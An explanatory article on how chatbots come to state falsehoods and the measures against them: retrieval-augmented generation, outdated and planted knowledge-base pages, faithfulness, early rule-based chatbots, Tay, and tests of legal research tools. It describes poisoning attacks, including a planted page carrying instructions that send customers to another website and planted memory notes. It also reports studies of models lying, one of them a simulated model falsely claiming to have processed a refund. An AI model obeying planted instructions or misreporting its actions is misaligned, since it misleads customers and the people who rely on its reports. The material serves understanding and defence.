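# Keeping a chatbot from stating falsehoods by protecting its knowledge base and controlling its sources

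## What a chatbot answers from and where falsehoods enter

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Shops, banks and public offices use chatbots to answer questions about their own rules. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. A chatbot can state falsehoods because its stored documents are wrong, outdated or tampered with, because it draws on bad websites, or because it distorts accurate material when composing an answer. Developers have worked on each of these problems, with measures that act at different points between the stored material and the finished answer.

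To see where falsehoods can enter, suppose an online shop used to accept returns for 30 days and extended this to 60 last spring. If a customer asks the shop's chatbot whether an item can be returned after 40 days, the correct answer is yes.

### From the question to the answer

The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine its output. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. No step in this loop looks up a fact. If the shop's old policy appeared in the training text, "30 days" is a likely continuation, and even if the shop was too small to appear there, 30 days is a plausible guess.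 Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which therefore names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. They suggest regenerating an answer several times to separate stale facts from inventions, because a stale fact comes back much the same each time while inventions vary. This test would probably fail for the shop, since a guess as conventional as 30 days would also come back each time.

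The software places the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the customer's message. The customer does not normally see it. The shop's prompt might include a name for the chatbot and instructions to be polite and answer only questions about orders. A line such as "refuse all returns after 30 days", whether an intruder added it or an employee forgot to delete it, can do wide damage because it is present in every conversation, whereas an old document matters only when a question brings it up.

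Since the weights are an unreliable source for one shop's rules, the developer will probably use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. The passages come from a knowledge base, which holds the documents, records or facts stored for the chatbot. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies run. Software first cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the chunks, ranks the chunks by relevance and returns the top few. A second model reranks these, and the best go to the language model that writes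 the answer.

Relevance is a poor guide to whether a page is still in force. If nobody deleted the old returns policy, the shop's knowledge base holds two pages on the same subject in nearly the same words. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar case. When a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", a question about the policy matches both versions about equally well, and the retriever cannot distinguish them without dates.

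An outdated page that gets through often decides the answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that dated official sources had since reversed. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then supplied the outdated one. The outdated document flipped 30% of the answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When the models were explicitly told to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. When the researchers supplied matching up-to-date evidence, the models they tested followed it in 97–100% of trials. RAG is useful because models readily follow documents, so a developer can hardly train this tendency away. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that stale passages were riskier than having no relevant passage,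 which suggests that the shop would do better to delete its old page even before the new one is ready.

A planted page enters by the same route. Poisoning means planting false or misleading material where a system will later read or learn from it. A dishonest seller with access to the help pages might add one that rules out all returns after 14 days, without touching the model or the customer's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that succeeded on 97% of its targeted questions in a standard test, using five planted passages per question.

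Integrity and provenance help distinguish the planted page from the outdated one. Stored data has integrity when nobody has changed it without permission. A document's provenance is the record of where it came from, who approved it and how it changed. The planted page violates the knowledge base's integrity, and a provenance record should expose it. The old returns policy is wrong even though its integrity may be intact and a manager's approval may be on file.

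Sometimes the model doesn't receive the page with the answer, either because nobody stored it or because the retriever missed it. In one case that Leung and colleagues describe, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so it ranked too low to reach the model. The same can happen with a returns policy if the software separates the sentence that mentions the 60 days from the heading that contains the word "returns".

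When a page is missing and the available evidence does not support an answer, a chatbot should usually abstain, meaning decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the passages contained enough for a definitive answer. When they did not, the leading models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But leading models also answered correctly in 35–62% of these cases, so making them abstain whenever the passages were insufficient would have suppressed many good answers.

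Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured that drawback on a small Llama model instructed to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It was right 83.7% of the time with no passages but only 77.6% with clean ones, partly because it declined questions it could otherwise answer, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The run without passages had to use a different instruction, so the gap is approximate. An instruction to abstain also offers little protection when a passage is on topic but wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible incorrect one, placed it among four passages that contained no answer, and found that prompting was not enough to make the small models in the study abstain.

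The model can also misread the right page. Leung and colleagues asked their system what sentences two defendants had received. It correctly gave four years for one, but for the other, who had received five years, it reported a right to appeal within 30 days. A returns page that allows 60 days in general and 30 for electronics could cause the same kind of confusion. Of 832 wrong answers on one English test set, their automatic classifier attributed 29% to chunking, 31% to retrieval, 7% to reranking and 33% to writing the answer. Misread passages accounted for 178 of the errors and fabrication for only 34. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators about the responsible stage only 58% of the time. They also describe a favourable case, since the study left out faulty and poisoned documents. When the researchers improved the chunking and passed more passages to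 the model, the errors fell to 534, more than half of which arose in writing the answer.

Many chatbots also draw on persistent memory, which consists of notes that the program saves from earlier conversations and reads again later. If the customer asked about returns a year ago, the notes may still contain "return period: 30 days", even if the period has since changed. An attacker can also plant a note, and Xu and colleagues class this with document poisoning because the note stays in memory and affects later conversations.

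The model receives the system prompt, the passages, the notes and the customer's question as one sequence of tokens. A planted page can therefore contain instructions as well as false facts. For instance, it could include an instruction to send every customer with a return to another website, and the model may treat that instruction as if the developer had written it.

### Falsehoods, lies and faithful answers

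Suppose the chatbot falsely replies, "No, you can only return items within 30 days." Whether this is also a lie depends on how the chatbot arrived at the answer. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI lie as a falsehood chosen because it serves the speaker, by a selection process that gave truth little or no weight. The usual definition of a human lie requires belief and intention, but this one omits them because it is unclear whether AI systems have either. By the paper's definition, a chatbot is lying if it denies late returns because its training rewarded savings on refunds, but not if it repeats an outdated page.

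Evans and colleagues also distinguish a truthful system, which states only what is true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because inspecting a system's beliefs is much harder than checking its statements against the world, and partly because a system under pressure to state a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it. Since no system can be right all the time, they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this. They think a falsehood that comes from a misleading source is probably not negligent. The shop's case is less clear, because the newer policy was in the same knowledge base.

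An answer is faithful if it follows from the supplied passages, whether or not those passages are true. "No, only 30 days" is faithful to the old page but false. A model that ignored the old page and guessed "yes" would give a true but unfaithful answer. Joren and colleagues likewise define sufficient context so that passages can count as sufficient even if the answer they contain is incorrect. They chose this definition because a running system has no answer key. Software can compare a draft answer with a passage at any time, but checking the passage itself requires another source known to be right.

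### Three families of measures

Measures against falsehoods fall into three groups, none of which covers every point where falsehoods can enter. The first group protects stored documents by controlling who may change them, recording their provenance or detecting alterations. The second controls what the chatbot reads by filtering or comparing retrieved passages, or by restricting it to certain websites. The third limits what the chatbot may say by fixing its wording, restricting its vocabulary, checking its draft against the passages, or requiring it to abstain.

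| Entry point | Protecting what is stored | Choosing what is read | Limiting what may be said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact in the weights | No | Partly: a current passage can override it | Partly: fixed wording or abstention |
| Altered instruction in the system prompt | Yes, if the change was unauthorised | No | Partly: fixed wording for sensitive topics |
| Outdated page | Only if someone also tracks dates and removes old versions | Partly: by preferring newer pages | Rarely: the answer is faithful to the page |
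| Planted page | Yes, if the check comes before storage | Partly: a convincing fake can pass | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Missing page | Only if someone deleted it without permission | Partly: through better search | Yes, through abstention |
| Misread page | No | Partly: with fewer distracting passages | Partly: by comparing the answer with the page |
| False note in memory | Partly: it can stop tampering but not an honest mistake | Partly: by leaving out doubtful notes | Rarely |

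Few published defences begin by protecting the stored material that most published attacks corrupt. Xu and colleagues reviewed work up to April 2026 and found that 42 of the 64 works on attacks begin by corrupting stored material, while only 4 of the 56 on defences begin by protecting it. Another 12 defences act during retrieval, 21 act after it, and the remaining 19 concern the secrecy of documents. The count probably understates how much protection exists in practice, since ordinary passwords and backups are seldom the subject of a paper on RAG. Still, the defences that researchers favour rest on assumptions an attacker can try to break. Comparing passages with one another works only while the bad ones are a minority, and filtering works only while they look unusual.

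### When the information is correct

The model can still incorrectly answer "no" even when every measure has worked: the old policy is gone, the model has the 60-day page, and nobody has tampered with anything.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs when given a reason to. They gave each model a task that encouraged a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide. They then asked it the underlying factual question several times in neutral terms. They treated a consistent answer as the model's belief and counted the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Among the ten models with individually listed rates, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation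 of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to present systems. The finding that a model can have a fact and still not state it is more durable.

A chatbot can also lie without being asked to. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) includes set-ups in which the system prompt only tells the model to act as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* includes a finding by the testing company Andon Labs that, in a simulation of running a business for a year, the model falsely told a customer it had processed a refund.

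Protecting the knowledge base cannot prevent this, and neither can choosing better passages, because both happen before the model starts writing. Limits on the answer apply as the model responds, but they only narrow its choices. If the permitted replies are "yes" and "no", the model can still give the false one. A check against the passages would catch some of these falsehoods, such as "no, only 30 days" when the 60-day page is at hand. It would not catch "your refund is on its way", because that sentence concerns an action, which no policy page can confirm or contradict. The shop could compare the sentence with its payment records, or let the payment software write the confirmation, but it would have to foresee each such statement. Ren and colleagues instead intervened on a model's internal representations, which made it more honest, though only partly.

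## Hand-written rules and closed vocabularies, 1966–2016

The first chatbots could not have invented a refund, because people had written their replies in advance. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes one of them, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that imitated a psychotherapist. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and ELIZA typed a response.

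ELIZA works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules for each. It scans the user's sentence for keywords and chooses the one the script's author ranked highest. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks whom in particular the user has in mind. A decomposition rule cuts the sentence into pieces, and a reassembly rule builds the reply. The decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would work with "admire" or a nonsense word, since they do not depend on the verb's meaning. When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA types a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user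 said earlier.

The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried with ELIZA held about 50 keywords, and the program needed almost no facts. He had it play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. A program that mostly asks questions states few falsehoods, although it can repeat a user's own, as in "Your boyfriend made you come here". It also can't answer factual questions, such as when a shop opens. Weizenbaum conceded that a principal aim so far had been to conceal ELIZA's lack of understanding. He wanted a successor that stored information about the world and showed users where its knowledge ended, which is an early argument for abstention.

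### Opening hours in ALICE

Richard Wallace built the first version of the chatbot ALICE in 1995, and more than 500 volunteers later contributed to it. Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, puts its size at about 41,000 categories, against roughly 200 for ELIZA. A category pairs a pattern, which describes what the user might type, with a template, which gives the reply. Authors write categories in Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML). McNeal and Newyear, in *Basic Components of AIML*, give an example for a library's opening hours, which a shop could adapt as follows:

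```
<category>
  <pattern>WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS</pattern>
  <template>We are open from 9 to 6, Monday to Saturday.</template>
</category>
```

Suppose a customer types "What are your hours?" The software removes the punctuation and converts the text to capitals, which gives WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS. It then looks for a matching pattern in a tree that has a branch for each word, so all patterns beginning with WHAT share their first branch. At each branching point it tries the wildcard "_", then the exact word, then the wildcard "*". Either wildcard can stand for one or more words. If the author used no underscores, the software follows WHAT, ARE, YOUR and HOURS in turn. The pattern and the customer's sentence end at the same point, and the software outputs the template stored there.

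"When do you close?" follows a different path and matches nothing unless the author has anticipated that wording. The author can add a category for it, with a template that uses AIML's redirection tag to send the software to WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS. The author then needs to write the hours only once.

Such a chatbot can output only what its author wrote and any words that a template copies from the user, whereas a language model composes sentences word by word. ALICE, for example, could save a user's name and insert it into later replies. If the user gave a false name, ALICE would repeat it, a small-scale version of the problem in later chatbots, where false notes can enter persistent memory.

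### How a written answer becomes false

If the shop starts closing at eight, the template above becomes false, but the software still matches questions to it just as before. If the author has copied the hours into several templates and corrects only some of them, the answer depends on how the customer words the question.

Wildcards cause falsehoods in another way. An author who wants to catch more questions might add the pattern WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS *. This also matches "What are your hours on Christmas Day?", so the chatbot gives a shop's normal hours even if the shop closes for Christmas. Without the wildcard, the question would have matched nothing and received a default reply. Wallace's (2001) AIML file of general knowledge contains the pattern HOW MANY DAYS * FEBRUARY, with a reply that February has 28 or 29 days. Unless a more specific pattern matches, "How many days until February?"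 gets the same reply, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

A wildcard can block a correct answer. In an example from McNeal and Newyear, a library does not lend e-books but lets visitors use Google e-books on its computers, and its chatbot has a template explaining this. If another category has the pattern _ EBOOKS *, a visitor who asks about Google e-books learns only that the library does not offer e-books, because the software tries the underscore first. McNeal and Newyear therefore recommend the asterisk in most cases. With asterisks, the software matches the more specific pattern in this example, but a visitor who asks about the average price of e-books on websites is still told that the library does not offer them.

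Authors may also accept falsehoods deliberately. Wallace designed ALICE for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human, and wanted its replies to be "believable, if not always truthful". He compared its wild guesses at arithmetic to Turing's imagined conversation in which the machine adds 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Wallace noted that AIML could have passed such sums to a calculator. A closed vocabulary lets the author control the answers, but this helps prevent falsehoods only if the author knows the truth and wants the chatbot to state it.

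### Facts stored in a database

A chatbot can store facts instead of finished sentences and work out its answers from them. If the database records that the shop closes at six on Fridays, the chatbot can use that entry to answer questions about closing times, late collections and Friday evenings. In the 1970s, researchers developed several ways to keep such facts consistent and draw conclusions from them.

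An integrity constraint is a rule that database entries must satisfy. Integrity here means consistency with the rules, not freedom from unauthorised changes. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* gives an example from a toy world of blocks. The database records that block C2 supports block C3, and someone tries to add that C3 supports C2. The program can detect the contradiction only if it has the rule that two blocks cannot support each other. A shop could similarly reject a closing time that is earlier than the opening time. That rule would not catch an employee typing five instead of six, since both are possible closing times.

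A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the facts and assumptions that support each conclusion, so that it can withdraw the conclusion when that support is withdrawn. Suppose the shop's database contains the entry "the summer timetable applies". The program has concluded from this that the shop opens on Sundays, and therefore that customers can collect orders then. When an employee withdraws the entry in September, the system follows the recorded links and withdraws both conclusions, unless something else supports them. An AIML author would have to find every template that mentions Sundays. But if nobody withdraws the outdated entry, the system keeps both it and the conclusions. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for the technique.

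Under the closed-world assumption, as Reiter (1977) defined it in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a program assumes that a simple positive statement is false if it cannot prove the statement from the database. If DB is the database and P is any such statement, the program in effect adds the set {not P : DB does not prove P} to DB and answers from both. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, so the program concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question open.

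The closed-world assumption saves people from having to enter negative facts by hand. If a shop has 1,000 products and 500 possible ingredients, and a typical product contains ten of them, about 490,000 of the 500,000 possible combinations are negative facts. Reiter thought the assumption justified in most applications, but he stressed that it "presumes total knowledge" of the subject. An airline has that knowledge of its own flights, but a shop may not know everything in its suppliers' recipes.

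Suppose the shop's database contains these entries:

| Product | Ingredient |
|---|---|
| Oat bar | Oats |
| Oat bar | Honey |
| Nut bar | Peanuts |

A customer with an allergy asks whether the oat bar contains peanuts. The program tries to prove that it does and fails, because the only entry for peanuts belongs to the nut bar. Under the closed-world assumption, it therefore concludes that the oat bar contains no peanuts, and the chatbot tells the customer so. But the label lists peanut flour as the third ingredient, and the employee who entered the data stopped after two. Every entry in the database is true, yet the answer is false and dangerous. An intruder could cause the same error by deleting a single true entry.

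Under the open-world assumption, the chatbot would answer, "I have no record of peanuts in the oat bar." This is true, but a hurried customer could take it as reassurance. The shop could also let the program rule out an ingredient only if an employee has marked the product's list as complete. The reliability of the answer would then depend on how accurately employees mark the lists.

Entries that list alternatives cause a different problem. If a label reads "peanut oil or sunflower oil", the program cannot prove that either oil is present, so it concludes that the product contains neither, which contradicts the label. Reiter showed that the closed-world assumption cannot introduce such contradictions into a consistent Horn database, a type that excludes entries like this one. The table above is a Horn database, so it avoids these contradictions, but that does not protect the customer with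 the allergy.

Developers may rely on the assumption without noticing. Reiter pointed out that many language-understanding programs had it built into their code, where someone checking only the stored facts would not find it.

### Material written by the public

Entering knowledge by hand is slow, and both IBM and Microsoft tried using text written by the public. IBM's Watson beat human opponents on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. At about that time, according to *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013), the IBM researcher Eric Brown tried to teach it slang from Urban Dictionary, a website whose users write the definitions. Watson could not distinguish polite language from profanity, and in a test it used "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. It had also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia. Brown's 35-person team built a profanity filter and removed Urban Dictionary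 from Watson's memory.

The problem here was rudeness, and Lev-Ram mentions no false answers. The two remedies would differ against falsehoods, because a filter against swearing lets through joke definitions written in polite words. Removing the dictionary gets rid of the jokes and the insults, but also the slang that Brown had wanted Watson to learn.

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter called Tay, which was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24 and learned from its conversations with them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Weizenbaum had hoped in 1966 for a program that would converse with many people and learn something from each. Wallace had warned against the idea years before Tay because he didn't trust the "facts" people would teach a machine.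 He reported that many of ALICE's users had tried to sabotage it with false information.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) reports that the company had built filters for its chatbot Tay, studied how different groups of users responded and stress-tested it. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. But within 24 hours of Tay's release, by the company's account, a group of users exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and Tay posted offensive words and images. These included falsehoods, since Motherboard describes Tay as denying the Holocaust.

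Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", and reports that Tay first parroted such material and later generated its own. A developer can switch off a function that repeats users' words, but if the chatbot has learned from their messages, the developer must also find and remove what it learned.

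Microsoft took Tay offline and promised to bring it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft said it was working on the vulnerability but described no specific change to the filters or to how Tay learned. On March 30, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during testing, and it posted about drugs.

### The work of keeping answers current

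Wallace instead put an editor, whom he called the botmaster, between the public and the chatbot. ALICE's software logged what users typed, and the botmaster wrote new replies, starting with the most common inputs. In a process Wallace called targeting, the software picked out inputs that had matched only through a wildcard and proposed more specific patterns. If "What are your hours on Christmas Day?" had matched WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS *, the software would propose WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS ON *, and the botmaster would write the reply. Users thus influenced which questions the chatbot covered, but the botmaster decided how it answered them.

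This is feasible because people tend to type the same things. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed to ALICE, and each first word was followed, on average, by one of only about two second words. Even so, Wallace expected a significant percentage of inputs to match only the catch-all pattern *. ALICE then picked a random line, such as "What's your favorite movie?", to steer the conversation back to subjects it covered. A shop's chatbot would do better to admit that it has no answer and give a telephone number.

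In *Streamlining Information Services Using Chatbots*, McNeal and Newyear (2013) recommend reading every conversation logged by a new chatbot. The logs reveal wordings that the chatbot's author missed, such as "e-books" where librarians think of "downloadables" or "digital media". They consider reviewing only flagged conversations more suitable for a mature chatbot, but this method can miss outdated answers. "What are your hours?" matches its pattern word for word, so the software never flags it, even if the hours have changed. Someone reading the whole log could catch the error only if they knew the new hours.

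A chatbot that gives only replies written in advance cannot make up a policy, but it covers only the questions its author foresaw, and its answers stay true only as long as someone keeps checking them. This work is manageable for a shop with thirty common questions and stable rules, and some developers who use language models still rely on fixed wording for their most sensitive answers. Open conversation takes far more work to cover. ALICE had 41,000 categories, but a typical run of the server used only a few thousand of them.

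## Answers drawn from approved documents, 2020–2026

A language model can answer questions that no template author foresaw, but its developer cannot directly correct an individual fact stored in it. In retrieval-augmented generation, people maintain the facts in a collection of passages they can read and edit, and a model uses those passages to write answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wrote that a model on its own cannot easily revise what it has stored, gives little insight into its answers and sometimes makes things up.

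Their knowledge base was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question the retriever selected five or ten chunks, and a small language model wrote the answer. One version of the system calculated the probability of an answer like this:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a retrieved passage. The retriever gives p(z | x), the weight of the passage, and the model gives p(y | x, z), the probability of writing that answer after reading that passage. The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the retriever gives a shop's new returns page a weight of 0.8 and the old page 0.2. If the model writes "60 days" with probability 0.9 after the new page and 0.1 after the old one, the total probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Later systems usually skip this weighting and put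 all the passages into one prompt.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing the source text would change a RAG system's answers without retraining the model. They asked it about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With Wikipedia from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 edition it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. Accuracy fell to 12% or less when the edition and the year did not match. In a separate comparison of 452 pairs of quiz clues, human judges found the RAG system's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the plain model's in 7.1%.

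Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, would probably never be entirely factual. A company can respond by limiting its chatbot to documents that its own experts have written or approved. Legal publishers already owned large, carefully edited databases, and on this basis they made strong claims about the accuracy of their products. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected some of these claims. Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, did not make up facts because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

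### What faithfulness guarantees

Such promises conflate the truth of the documents with the faithfulness of the answers. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) formally define an utterance as faithful if one or more of the statements supplied to the chatbot together entail it, meaning that the utterance cannot be false if those statements are all true.

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives two statements:

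- k1: Orders over $50 ship free.
- k2: The blue kettle costs $55.

Suppose a customer asks whether the kettle ships free if they order nothing else. "Yes" is a faithful answer because it follows from k1 and k2 together, though from neither alone. But if the shop raised the free-shipping threshold to $75 yesterday and nobody edited k1, that answer is false. "No, you would pay for delivery" is now true but unfaithful, because no subset of K entails it. Software that compares answers only with K would approve the false answer and reject the true one. It would do the same if an attacker had planted k1.

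The definition also allows contradictory answers when documents disagree. If K contains both the 30-day and the 60-day returns policy, either answer counts as faithful because it follows from one of the pages.

Dziri and colleagues add that when K does not contain the answer, a chatbot should admit ignorance and then continue the conversation with what K does contain. But developers had been training chatbots on conversations in which people often said things their sources did not support. In the popular collection *Wizard of Wikipedia*, people were supposed to base their replies on sentences from Wikipedia, but only 20.9% of the replies were faithful. In one conversation, somebody who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other person surfs. The other person, who has only a definition of surfing to work from, replies that they absolutely love to surf. A chatbot trained on this reply may claim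 to surf as well.

The researchers paid workers to correct the replies, and the workers changed 84.7% of them. In a sample of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful. Models trained on the corrected conversations were significantly more faithful than those trained on the originals, so part of the tendency to ignore a supplied passage came from bad training examples.

### A test of legal research tools

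Law is a demanding test for approved documents because a lawyer needs an answer that is true and supported by the source it cites. Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not later select those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exams, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

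The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for its main claims. A grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

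| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

For comparison, GPT-4 working without documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The databases therefore helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. The researchers deliberately chose challenging questions, so a lawyer would see different rates in everyday work.

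Ask Practical Law AI drew on the narrowest collection, articles by the publisher's own lawyers, and gave complete answers to fewer than half of the questions. Even with this narrow collection, the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The same was true of Westlaw's tool. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more claims that could be wrong.

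The tools occasionally fabricated material outright, but more often they linked to a real document and misdescribed it. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it presented the defendant company's promise to respect players' intellectual property as the court's ruling. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court cannot do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge. LexisNexis could still call that citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that the link worked, but a lawyer would have to read the case to discover the mistake.

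By the time the study appeared in a journal in 2025, the publishers had changed their products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the study to current versions. The same article reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product. The lawyer had apparently used it after August 2025. The case suggests that lawyers still need to check the output, though one brief cannot establish an error rate.

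### Scores from late 2025

Broader tests give newer models the right document, so retrieval cannot cause errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes one such test, FACTS Grounding. Each task supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens on a subject such as finance, medicine or law, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

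A chatbot could do well on such a test by writing almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3" is a safe answer, but it does not explain the fall. The researchers therefore also fail answers that do not properly address the request.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's older o3 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored lower, at 69.0%, although it was better at recalling facts without a document (76.4% against 63.2%). A developer who switches to a newer model therefore cannot assume that it will keep more closely to the documents.

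The scores are approximate because two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, graded the answers. The researchers compared both with human graders on 320 answers. The published rates imply that GPT-5 rejected 69 of the 252 answers the humans accepted, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 they rejected. GPT-5's strictness probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Google built the test, and its models score highest on it. Using a judge from a second company reduces the risk of favouritism but may not remove it.

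*FaithJudge*, another method from 2025, gives the judging model a few answers about the same document that people have marked up, as examples of subtle errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), its verdicts agree with human ones much more closely than those of judging models given no such examples or of models specially trained to detect hallucinations. The related paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), focuses on summaries and concludes that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text. Vectara, a company that has ranked models on such summaries since 2023, later introduced a larger and harder set of documents to test models such as GPT-5.

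The best model tested on FACTS Grounding in late 2025 kept entirely to the document and addressed the request in only about three out of four long answers. Newer models may do better. A shop's answers are usually shorter and so contain fewer claims that could be wrong, but even at an error rate of 2%, a shop that answers 5,000 customers a day would give 100 unfaithful answers daily.

### Missing, misread and overridden passages

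The legal tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could look for the likely causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which excerpts had reached the model.

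Retrieval can fail even when the database is complete. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar phrase with an unrelated meaning. For a question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The legal issue was negligence, but identifying it before the search would have required some legal analysis.

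A system can sometimes answer correctly even when none of the passages it retrieves contain the answer. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right in 11.8% of such cases. It could draw on what the model had learned in training or piece the answer together from clues. The same ability lets a chatbot fill gaps in a shop's documents with plausible guesses.

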